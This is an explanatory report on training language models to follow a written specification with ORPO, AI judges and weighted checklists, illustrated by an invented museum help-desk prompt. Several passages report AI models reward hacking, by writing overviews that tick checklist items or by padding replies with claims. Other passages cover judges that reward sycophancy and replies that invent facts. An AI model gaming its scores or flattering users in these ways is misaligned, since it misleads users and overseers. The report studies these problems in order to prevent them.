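# Training language models to follow a stated specification with ORPO and AI judges

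## What the training does and the terms it uses

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Training changes those probabilities. When an organisation deploys a model, someone usually writes a specification, which states how the model should reply, including what it may talk about, how long its replies may be and what it must refuse. The specification can be a few lines, a set of principles or a document of many pages.

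A developer can try to make a model follow a specification by including it at the start of every conversation or by training the model on it. In one training method, a second language model, the AI judge, compares replies against the specification. The better and worse replies then serve as examples for a training loss, the quantity that training reduces. This report covers a loss called ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which trains the model to imitate the better reply and mildly penalises the worse one.

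### System prompts, and a museum's

The most common short specification is the system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, gathered 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and found that those for chat assistants average about 5,600 words. Most of the text in the collection resembles a configuration file. By a deliberately simple count, 58% of the words deal with tools and protocols and about 5% with safety. Nearly all the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

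A much smaller, invented example will serve from here on. A museum runs a help desk on a language model, and its system prompt has four rules:

1. Use only facts from the visitor sheet.
2. If the sheet lacks the answer, say so and give the phone number, 555-0142.
3. Write at most 60 words.
4. Keep a plain tone, without exclamation marks.

The visitor sheet, pasted below the rules, gives the galleries' opening times, ticket prices and directions but doesn't mention the café. A visitor asks when the café is open.

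The model might write a warm, polished reply: "What a lovely way to round off your visit. Our café is open every day from 10 am to 5 pm, with fresh cakes and coffee served beside the garden windows. Do stop by after the galleries, and we look forward to welcoming you." It might also write a curt one: "The café's hours are not on the visitor sheet. Call 555-0142."

The warm reply is better written. At 44 words it meets the length rule, and it meets half of the tone rule because it has no exclamation mark. Whether it is also "plain" is arguable, and someone will have to settle that before a judge can apply the rule. But the warm reply invents the hours, the cakes and the windows, and a family may arrive at half past four to find the door locked. The curt reply breaks none of the rules.

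### Why a model may not follow its system prompt

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models learn to give a system prompt authority over later messages from training examples, rather than being programmed to do so, and can therefore get it wrong, by accident or under attack. They also found that models often miss instructions even when the prompt and the user don't conflict. In one of their tests, the system prompt set up an assistant for sales emails and told it to stay off other topics. A user who could not cancel an Apple TV subscription asked for a "cold email" to Tim Cook. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, wrote the email even though it had nothing to do with sales.

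Models are much less likely to follow every rule when they are given more of them. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with one to twelve rules that a short program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. With eight rules, the models met any given rule about 41% of the time and met all eight in 5.7% of replies. The chance of meeting every rule fell below 50% at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models.

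Failures were nearly independent, so small lapses compound. A model that kept each museum rule in 90% of its replies, with independent slips, would keep all four in about 66% (0.9⁴). Vasileva's rules are more unusual than a museum's and were in an ordinary prompt, so the absolute figures do not carry over to the help desk, but the compounding should. Real system prompts have enough rules for this to matter, since Mu and colleagues counted an average of 5.1 checkable ones per prompt in two public collections. Workarounds at the time of writing the reply helped little in Vasileva's test. Planning first had no effect on the threshold, and self-correction or five attempts moved it by one or two rules. A higher success rate on each rule did help, and training can provide that kind of improvement.

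Long conversations make the problem worse. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had the system prompt "answer only in French" while a user kept asking in English for the next chapter. The model stayed in French for all eight turns in 78% of conversations. Increasing the model's attention to the system prompt raised that to between 84% and 91%, though with 32 conversations per condition the difference could be due to chance. Model size also seems to matter. In single replies of 2,048 tokens, the same model wrote entirely in French 84% of the time, compared with 31% for a model a third as large.

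McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark* and found that they followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average when a user explicitly asked for something it forbade. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a literature review, adds that models do not enforce all the rules in a prompt equally. Earlier training may be part of the reason. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that developers usually train models to be helpful and harmless, and that a system prompt may fail to override those habits when it conflicts with them. The café question involves such a conflict, and a model with a strong habit of answering will tend to answer it.

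### What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

An obvious remedy is to show the model good replies through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to reproduce example replies token by token. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the example's next token, so lowering the loss raises that probability. SFT is good at adapting a model to a domain. A few hundred sample answers from the museum would probably teach it to write about galleries and tickets in short sentences.

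The loss has no term for a bad reply, however. Raising the probability of the right token at some position lowers the combined probability of the other tokens, since the total stays at one, but the loss doesn't specifically target the tokens that would make a reply false. A reply that invents an opening time and one that admits not knowing it occur in the same context and use mostly the same words, so training that makes one more likely can make the other more likely too.

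Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred replies from a set of human comparisons. The probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, and at times a rejected reply was the more probable of the two. This result comes from one small, older model, but the loss has no penalty for rejected replies at any model size.

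Mu and colleagues found a similar pattern with system prompts. Starting from Llama 3 8B and three other base models, they got modest gains from better SFT examples, and large gains on some tests when they then trained on good and bad replies together. They attribute much of the benefit to the bad replies, and suggest that it may be related to rules having clear right and wrong answers. The second stage also added about 30,000 examples, so the extra data may account for part of the gain.

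### Pairs and judges

Each training example is a preference pair, meaning two replies to the same input, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". For the café question, the curt reply is labeled "chosen" and the warm reply "rejected".

Someone has to hand out the labels. A human rater, a person whom the developer pays or asks to compare or score replies, can do it. An AI judge is a language model that does the same job after prompting or training for it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the operation as

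R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ),

where the judge J takes n candidate replies and returns a result R. With n = 1 the judge looks at a reply on its own; with n = 2 it compares a pair. The result can be a score for each reply, a ranking, or a selection of the best.

A judge asked only "which reply is better?" decides by general quality and could well pick the warm reply, since it answers the visitor's question. A specification-conditioned judge has the specification in its prompt, along with an instruction to decide by that text and not by general quality. Li and colleagues list this under rule augmentation, which means putting principles or scoring rubrics into the judge's prompt. The museum's judge also needs the visitor sheet, because without it no judge, human or AI, could tell that the café's hours are invented.

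Mu and colleagues built judges of this sort for their tests, writing a separate judge prompt for each system prompt, with its rules picked out by hand. The judge's pass-or-fail verdicts matched their own labels on 94% of 134 replies. Pass-or-fail rules like these are relatively easy to judge, and agreement may be lower where a rule is vague or the worse reply reads more smoothly.

Fidelity is how far a reply does what the specification requires. Fluency is how polished and natural the reply sounds, whatever its content. The warm reply is fluent but unfaithful, while the curt reply is faithful but not especially fluent. A reply can be both, such as "I'm afraid the café's hours aren't on our visitor sheet, but you can ask us on 555-0142", and a museum would rather send that than either of the two above. The warm and curt replies are more useful for checking a judge, because a judge that scores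 replies on polish will prefer the wrong one.

### The procedure from start to finish

The developer first breaks the specification, here the four rules and the visitor sheet, into criteria. A criterion is one requirement that a judge can check on a single reply. "At most 60 words" is already a criterion, and a program can count the words without a judge. "Use only facts from the visitor sheet" requires a judge to compare the reply with the sheet.

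Then the developer collects questions that visitors might ask, including many that the sheet cannot answer, and has the model write several replies to each. The replies differ because the model samples its tokens at random, so it may acknowledge in one reply that the information is missing and invent hours in another. The judge then compares the replies, and its clear verdicts become preference pairs. Because the order of the replies can affect the verdict, developers commonly run each comparison twice with the order swapped and count it as a tie if the verdicts disagree.

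The developer trains the model on the pairs using ORPO, which raises the probability of the chosen reply, as SFT would, and adds a penalty based on how the odds of the chosen reply compare with those of the rejected one. The developer then tests the new model on questions not used in training and compares it with the starting model.

This kind of training can be done on a small scale. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model with 0.6 billion parameters sound more like speech. The researchers sampled eight replies to each of 32 prompts and formed 382 pairs, each made up of two replies of similar length to the same prompt. An AI judge compared every pair twice and gave the same verdict both times for 307 of them. The first training run used 89 pairs and took four and a half minutes of GPU time. In 24 blind comparisons on held-out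 material, the trained model won 18, lost two and tied four. This result is encouraging, but the 95% interval on the win rate is wide, from 0.71 to 0.94. The project used DPO as its loss, and ORPO, a related method, could be used instead.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a larger case, in which the developers drew four replies per prompt and ended with 12,204 pairs for a model of 8 billion parameters. They collected no human preference labels because they lacked the resources. They ranked the replies using the judge's scores, the language of the model's written reasoning, and the lengths of the reasoning and the reply, so a pair's label does not necessarily depend only on the judge's scores.

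### Where the method comes from

Learning from comparisons predates chat assistants. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared pairs of short stretches of a program's behaviour, and the program learned to produce the preferred kind with no other reward signal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this to language models in three steps: SFT on replies written by human labelers, training a reward model to predict which replies labelers would prefer, and reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score. Labelers preferred the output of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the preferences were mostly those of about 40 contractors and the researchers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues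 (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used an early specification-conditioned judge. They wrote about ten principles, had a language model decide which of two replies better fitted a principle, and trained a preference model on those verdicts, keeping human labels for helpfulness. One reason was to state the training objective in a short list that anyone can read, instead of leaving it implicit in tens of thousands of private labels.

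All of that work still needed a separate reward or preference model and a round of reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can be trained toward the same objective with a loss on the pairs themselves. Their method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. It measures the change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model that limits how far training moves the new one. DPO normally follows a round of SFT. ORPO, introduced by Hong and colleagues in 2024, removes both the extra round and the reference model by adding an odds-ratio penalty to the SFT loss itself. Several other losses appeared in the same few years. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) compares seven methods, including reinforcement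 learning from human feedback, and lists a single stage as the distinguishing property only for ORPO.

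## Turning a specification into criteria for a judge

To give a judge its criteria, the developer can paste the whole specification into the judge's prompt, break it into a fixed rubric that applies to every reply, or have a language model write a separate checklist for each question.

Pasting in the whole specification takes the least work and leaves nothing out, but the judge has to work out which passages apply and which matter most. That is easy with the museum's four rules but harder with a long document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave three leading models of the time the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and asked whether various replies complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the replies. The test questions were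 deliberately awkward, so agreement on everyday ones is probably higher, but labels based on such verdicts would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

With a fixed rubric, the judge applies the same criteria to every question, which makes scores comparable across questions. But those criteria may be too general to cover what a particular question requires. A checklist written for that question can cover it, but a person or a model has to write thousands of checklists, and some will be bad.

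### From rules to criteria

A rule written for a model often needs rewriting before a judge can use it to score responses. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends yes/no questions that each cover a single aspect of quality and that together cover most of what matters. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, recommend much the same, and add that a higher score should always mean more of the same behaviour and that the judge should have all the information it needs to score each item, including what to do when the item doesn't apply.

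The museum's fourth rule requires both a plain tone and no exclamation marks. A program can search for exclamation marks, but "plain" needs a definition. The museum might define it as "no compliments and no advertising language". The warm reply would then fail because it includes the phrase "lovely way to round off your visit".

The second rule also contains two requirements, since a reply can give the phone number without admitting that the sheet lacks the answer. The rule applies only to questions the sheet doesn't answer. When a visitor asks for a ticket price that is on the sheet, the judge should mark the rule as not applicable, so that a correct answer isn't penalized for leaving out the phone number.

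Language models are poor at counting, so a program should check anything countable. In the checklist study, a model wrote these programs and was instructed to do so only when a simple function could check the requirement exactly. For example, a function can check exactly for Arabic characters, but not for whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams, because a reply can express that in many ways.

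*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also uses exact checks first and language models for the rest. To remove shortcuts, it shows the judge only the context each criterion needs. For the museum, the judge that checks facts would see the visitor sheet, but the judge that checks tone would not.

### A checklist for each instruction

The method in the checklist study is called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). It started with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, supplied replies of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then wrote a checklist of the ways a reply could fail and gave each item an importance weight from 0 to 100.

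The researchers also tried asking for a checklist from the instruction alone, but these checklists tend to repeat the instruction. Sample replies reveal failures that its wording doesn't suggest. For the café question, some samples would invent hours, and others would give the phone number without admitting that the hours are missing, so a checklist based on them would probably cover both failures. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers preferred the failure-based checklist 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The failure-based checklists also led to better trained models on two of the three benchmarks used to compare them, and to about the same result on the third.

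To build the training pairs, the researchers sampled two replies to each instruction from the model they wanted to improve. The 72B model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on each checklist item. It did this 25 times, and the researchers took the mean. If a program could check the item, they averaged its result, either 0 or 100, with the judge's mean score. The total for a reply is the weighted average

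S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score on item i and wᵢ is that item's importance weight. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, labeled the higher-scoring reply "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trained on these pairs with DPO.

Averaging a program's exact result with a judge's opinion can help when the program misses a bad reply. In one of the study's examples, the instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and one reply was a jumble of fragments from several languages. The program gave it 100, while the judge with the checklist gave it 0. Without a checklist, the same judge gave 100 to both the jumble and a correct translation. For a word limit, though, the program is always right, so the museum could use its result alone.

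The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using the same 72B judge in three ways, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. The InFoBench figure is the percentage of requirements met on a benchmark of instructions with many requirements. The FollowBench figure is the percentage of replies that meet every constraint.

| What the judge scored | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 |
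| Overall quality, without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| Four fixed qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| A checklist for each instruction | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Training on the verdicts of a judge without a checklist made the model slightly worse at following instructions. The judges with and without a checklist both gave 25 scores per reply, with nearly identical prompts, so the extra sampling does not explain the gap. The size of the 72B model does not explain it either, because the 7B model's InFoBench result fell to 73.5 when the researchers trained it to imitate the 72B model's replies.

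Reward models did better than RLCF on some tests. On AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, training with the specialised reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave a win rate of 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for RLCF. After a correction for reply length, the rates were closer, at 41.5% and 37.1%. The same reward model was also slightly ahead on Arena-Hard, another general test. But it lowered the FollowBench result from 71.4 to 69.5, and the strict result on IFEval, which tests rules that a program can check, from 72.5 to 68.0. A developer who wants replies that people generally like might therefore choose the reward model. The checklist looks safer for making a model follow a specification, although its lead over the best reward model on InFoBench was only 0.6 points.

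The checklist was also worse than the reward models at predicting which reply earlier annotators had preferred, especially on safety questions, where it was right 71% of the time, compared with 93% for Skywork. The researchers don't offer RLCF as a substitute for safety training. The results come from one family of models, with DPO as the loss and a judge ten times the size of the model being trained. When the researchers started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, plain SFT did better than RLCF on FollowBench.

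Early versions of RLCF led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing the task. The researchers added the same item to every checklist, with the full weight of 100, requiring the reply to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

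The museum's rules have a similar gap, because none of them requires the model to answer a question that the sheet does answer. A model trained on the four rules could learn to send every visitor to 555-0142 and would lose points only if the judge noticed that "it's not on the sheet" was false. The museum should add a fifth criterion requiring the reply to give the answer if the sheet has it.

Grading with 25 scores per item took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with about three hours for each training run. Using five scores per item cut the grading to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit, although gains on FollowBench became less consistent. The noise left after averaging partly explains both results. If single scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of five has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the mean of 25 has one of 4. Five scores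 are enough to distinguish a reply that invents hours from one that doesn't, but may not be enough to distinguish two replies that differ slightly in tone.

### Scoring one reply or comparing two

RLCF scores each reply separately, then compares the totals. Comparing two replies directly can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, since a judge scoring one reply at a time may give both 80.

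Comparing two replies directly also makes irrelevant differences stand out more. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs a judge had already ranked and rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the replies directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately.

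In another test, both replies met all the formatting rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave the replies equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. These judges were open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better. The difference matters because a developer can discard ties before training, but if the judge wrongly picks a winner, that choice becomes a training label.

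Judges also give inconsistent verdicts when they compare the same pair repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most frequent verdict on that pair. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the reply in first position on 21 of the 29 pairs. The other did so on 17, which could be chance. Yagubyan chose replies of nearly equal quality, so verdicts should be steadier on pairs with a clear difference. The order of the replies varied between trials, which may explain some of the reversals.

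Repeating a comparison reduces random error. If a judge picks the better reply 80% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of three will be right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94% of the time. Close comparisons need more verdicts. Yagubyan's judges needed an average of 11 verdicts for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. But repetition can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. A judge that favours whichever reply comes first, for example, has to see the pair in both orders.

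The usual method, which counts a tie when the two verdicts differ, discards information about how confident the judge was each time. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, add up the probabilities that the judge gives to each outcome in the two orders and choose the outcome with the largest sum. Suppose that a judge compares the museum's warm and curt replies and gives these probabilities:

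| Order | Warm reply better | Tie | Curt reply better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply first | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Curt reply first | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Sum | 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.10 |

The judge picks the warm reply in the first order and the curt one in the second, so the usual method gives a tie. The curt reply wins on the sums because the judge was more confident when it picked that one.

Using only a judge's most likely score loses information in a similar way. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale gives one reply a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both replies get a 4, but their expected scores (the sum of each possible score times its probability) are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang and colleagues use this expected score, with a 100-point scale for finer distinctions. The probabilities aren't available for some hosted models,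 but averaging repeated scores, as in RLCF, estimates the same quantity.

Wang and colleagues developed these methods because they found that a judge's scores often conflict with its comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge and a five-point scale, the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. The comparisons also conflicted with one another in 15.2% of sets of five replies. In these sets, the judge either preferred replies in a cycle, such as A to B, B to C and C to A, or judged A tied with B and B tied with C but A not tied with C. Most of the inconsistencies involved ties. These may not all be errors, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

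The new methods reduced the conflicts between scores and comparisons to 14.9% of pairs and the inconsistent sets to 4.4%. Accuracy improved much less. The judge's comparisons matched the human-verified labels 81.6% of the time, up from 80.4%, though a much smaller judge improved from 72.1% to 78.9%. Part of the gain in consistency comes from how a conflict is defined, since a pair counts as one when the judge gives equal scores but states a preference. A finer scale produces fewer equal scores, and so fewer conflicts, even if the judge is no better.

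Some evidence suggests that the finer scores help training. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on pairs that the judge had scored each way. The win rate on a later version of AlpacaEval was 24.2% with the finer scores and 20.9% with the five-point scale. After correcting for length, the rates were 20.5% and 19.1%.

For the museum, this evidence favours scoring each criterion separately, several times, and checking close pairs by comparing them directly in both orders.

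### Weighing the criteria

Scores on separate criteria still have to become one verdict. Two more replies to the café question show how much depends on this step.

Reply C is short: "The café is open every day from 10 am to 5 pm. For anything else, call 555-0142."

Reply D is honest but takes 68 words: "Thank you so much for getting in touch, and what a good question! I have looked carefully through the whole of the visitor sheet, and I am very sorry to tell you that the café's opening hours are not on it anywhere! The best thing to do is to call the museum on 555-0142, and all of us here do hope that you have a truly wonderful visit!"

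The museum cares most about facts, so it gives that rule a weight of 100, the fallback rule 80, length 40 and tone 20. Reply C gets half marks on the fallback rule because it gives the number but doesn't state that the sheet lacks the answer.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only from the sheet | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fallback (admits the gap, gives the number) | 80 | 50 | 100 |
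| At most 60 words | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Plain tone, no exclamation marks | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Average with equal weights | | 62.5 | 50 |
| Average with the stated weights | | 41.7 | 75 |

With equal weights, C, the reply that invents the hours, wins. With the museum's weights, C scores (0 × 100 + 50 × 80 + 100 × 40 + 100 × 20) / 240 = 41.7, while D scores (100 × 100 + 100 × 80) / 240 = 75. D wins whenever the weight on facts plus half the weight on the fallback rule exceeds the weight on length plus the weight on tone. Here those sums are 140 and 60, so the museum could change its weights considerably and D would still win.

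Even with good weights, a reply can make up for a serious fault with minor virtues. The reply "The café's hours aren't on the sheet, but it usually opens at 10. Call 555-0142" fails on facts but gets full marks on everything else, so it scores 58.3. It would beat C and tie with an honest reply that was too long, used exclamation marks and left out the phone number. The museum may prefer a hard rule that no reply with an invented fact can be "chosen", whatever its total. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* likewise treats some failures as critical, including endless repetition and replies in the wrong language, and handles them explicitly when it combines the scores.

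The kind of criterion matters as well as its weight. A criterion can require something to be present, such as the phone number, or something to be absent, such as an invented fact. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 90.2% of the weight was on items that required a reply to contain something. The trained model wrote longer replies with more claims. It met 42.5% of those items, up from 27.6% before training, but did worse on the items that required something to be absent. A judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

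A better judge would not have been enough to prevent this. In the experiment, reported in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges gave less credit for items that a reply had not really met, but they still could not penalise faults that the rubric left out. The museum should expect a milder form of the problem, because the experiment used reinforcement learning, which puts more sustained pressure on the score than a single round of training on fixed pairs. The museum's rules on facts and length also offer some protection, since both penalise excess.

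### Ambiguous rules and rules that conflict

Weights can settle a trade-off between criteria only if the judge can tell what each criterion requires. Zhang and colleagues looked for places where a specification leaves this unclear. They generated more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two reasonable values, and collected replies from twelve models. They checked the replies from the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, by majority vote of the three judges.

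Disagreement between the models was a useful warning sign. Where the five OpenAI models differed most, all five replies failed the check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. When five quite different replies all break the rules, the rules themselves may be at fault. Under one principle in the Model Spec, for example, models should assume that users have good intentions, while other principles restrict dangerous information. If a researcher asks for something with both legitimate and harmful uses, a model can break a principle whether it helps or refuses.

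The judges also read the same wording differently. A parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. OpenAI's o3 judged the reply compliant because it contained no false statements, but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because leaving out two established theories sacrificed accuracy. Across 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, while o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most to interpretation rather than oversight. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, so some of the specific problems may be gone.

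Similar questions arise with four rules. If the sheet gives the galleries' closing time as 5 pm and the model writes that the café "probably closes by then too", one judge could accept this as an inference from the sheet and another could reject it as a new claim. The museum can settle the matter by adding a line to the criterion, ideally with an example of a reply that fails. Rules can also conflict. If a visitor asks for the opening times of all the galleries and the full list takes 90 words, the fifth criterion, to give the answer if the sheet has it, conflicts with the 60-word limit. The museum could rely on the weights to resolve this, but it would do better to write down the exception, because both the help desk's model and the judge need it.

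To find such passages with little effort, the developer can have two different judge models score a sample of replies against each criterion, read the cases where they differ, and revise the text before building any pairs. A plain compliance check can also miss differences in helpfulness between replies that all comply. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the models refused, and some also suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judge passed every reply, so its verdicts did not distinguish the more helpful ones and would have produced no preference pairs.

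Even when criteria are clear, the verdict can depend on how they are applied. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) took lists of principles that a language model had inferred from existing preference data and applied each list in different ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and picked the better of two replies. In another, a model voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, when random choices would agree on half. Dropping weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised agreement to 78%, though the margins of error overlap.

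Replies C and D show how this can happen. D is better on facts and fallback, and C is better on length and tone, so a majority vote over the four criteria ends in a tie. An average with equal weights favours C, but the museum's weights favour D, as does a strict priority order with facts first. The four rules, as the museum first wrote them, don't specify which method to use. A judge that reads the whole list will use its own method, which the developer can't see.

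The verdicts also depend on which model is the judge. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72% of the time. A single model agreed with itself on 81% of repeated runs, so random variation accounts for much of the disagreement, though probably not all. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a list of principles and the system that applies it need to be tested together. A developer who switches judge models should check the new verdicts against the old ones before mixing them in one training set.

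### Turning a constitution into weighted criteria

Gaebler and colleagues tried to make the whole process explicit for a much longer specification, Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 divide the document into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, the source passage and guidance for the judge.

They then revised the items over several rounds. They split an item on political balance into two, one for how fully a reply develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, because a single scale can't distinguish a reply that develops both from one that develops neither. They also had another model score the same replies repeatedly to find items that gave inconsistent results. Many items rarely come up in any given setting, so the experiments used only 89, mostly ones on which replies varied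 enough to be informative.

Sycophancy, which means changing one's judgment to please the user, needed a different kind of check. The judge can't tell from the reply alone whether praise for a poem is flattery or deserved, so Gaebler and colleagues let the judge request a new reply to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the assessment of the poem changes, the original reply was sycophantic.

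To estimate the weights, the researchers had each of three open models score a set of replies on the 89 items and rank the same replies using the constitution as a guide. They then fitted a statistical model to find the weights that best predicted the rankings from the scores. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B, and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma had been ranking sycophantic replies higher even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. If the judge had simply read the constitution and named a winner, the same tendency would have passed into the training data with no visible trace.

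Because the weight was explicit, Gaebler and colleagues could change it into a penalty. They then picked the highest-scoring reply to each prompt and trained the models on those replies with SFT. After training, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it, including for a type of text that was not in the training data. Changing other weights worked similarly, but sometimes had side effects. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made replies more helpful but also more harmful on prompts where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

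These experiments support writing the weights down, whether a developer sets them by hand, as the museum does, or estimates them from rankings. They don't show how the weights would work with ORPO, since the researchers trained only on the best reply, without rejected replies. The researchers also picked replies from a fixed pool, which gives a model little opportunity to exploit errors in the scoring. Even with a 329-item rubric, a developer can't directly control behaviour the rubric omits.

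## Building the chosen and rejected responses

Clear criteria let a judge rank two replies, but what the model learns also depends on which replies the developer pairs. Training can lower the loss through any difference between the two, including differences unrelated to the specification.

The museum's warm and curt replies make a bad training pair. The chosen reply, the curt one, has 11 words. The warm reply has 44, and besides inventing the hours, it compliments the visitor and ends with a welcome. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to write very short replies, or to stop being friendly, without becoming more honest.

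To build a pair, the developer can use the judge to rank several replies sampled from the model, revise a weak reply just enough to fix it, or reject a good reply that a model wrote for a different system prompt. These methods differ mainly in what varies between the two replies besides how well they follow the specification.

### Ranking the model's own replies

The simplest method is to sample both replies from the model. The rejected replies are then mistakes the model makes, and it can already write the chosen ones. Sharing a source also usually gives the two replies a similar style, although the developer can't control what else differs.

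The method needs at least one good and one bad reply to the same question. Suppose the model invents the café's hours in 90% of its replies. Four samples will then include both kinds only 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), and eight samples 57% of the time. If the model invents the hours in half its replies, four samples will include both kinds 88% of the time. Sampling therefore produces few pairs for the rules the model breaks most often, where it most needs training.

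### Revising a weak reply

If every sample breaks a rule, another model can repair one of them. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). The model in training writes the rejected reply, and a stronger model improves it with as few changes as possible to produce the chosen one. In one example, the revision keeps the answer's outline and corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three.

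For the museum, a revision could produce this pair, which is much better than the warm and curt replies:

| | Reply to the café question |
|---|---|
| Chosen | "I'm afraid our visitor sheet doesn't list the café's opening hours. To find out when it is open, please call the museum on 555-0142." |
| Rejected | "I'm afraid our visitor sheet doesn't list the café's opening hours. It normally opens with the galleries, but please call the museum on 555-0142." |

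The rejected reply breaks only the rule about facts. Both replies have 24 words, the same tone and the same first sentence, so a model can't learn to prefer the chosen one based on length or friendliness.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared four ways of building pairs from the same 32,000 prompts by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo revised replies, served as the stronger model, and judged Llama's own replies. They tested Llama on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, where it scored 41.45% before training. The table gives the largest gain in percentage points among 18 checkpoints saved during each training run. Word overlap is the share of distinct tokens that the two replies in a pair have in common.

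| How the pair is made | Word overlap | Gain with DPO | Gain with the best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model revises the model's reply (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 |
| Judge ranks two of the model's own replies | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 |
| Judge ranks replies from other models | 18% | 1.10 | 2.70 |
| Stronger model writes a new reply, always chosen | 24% | −5.00 | 2.45 |

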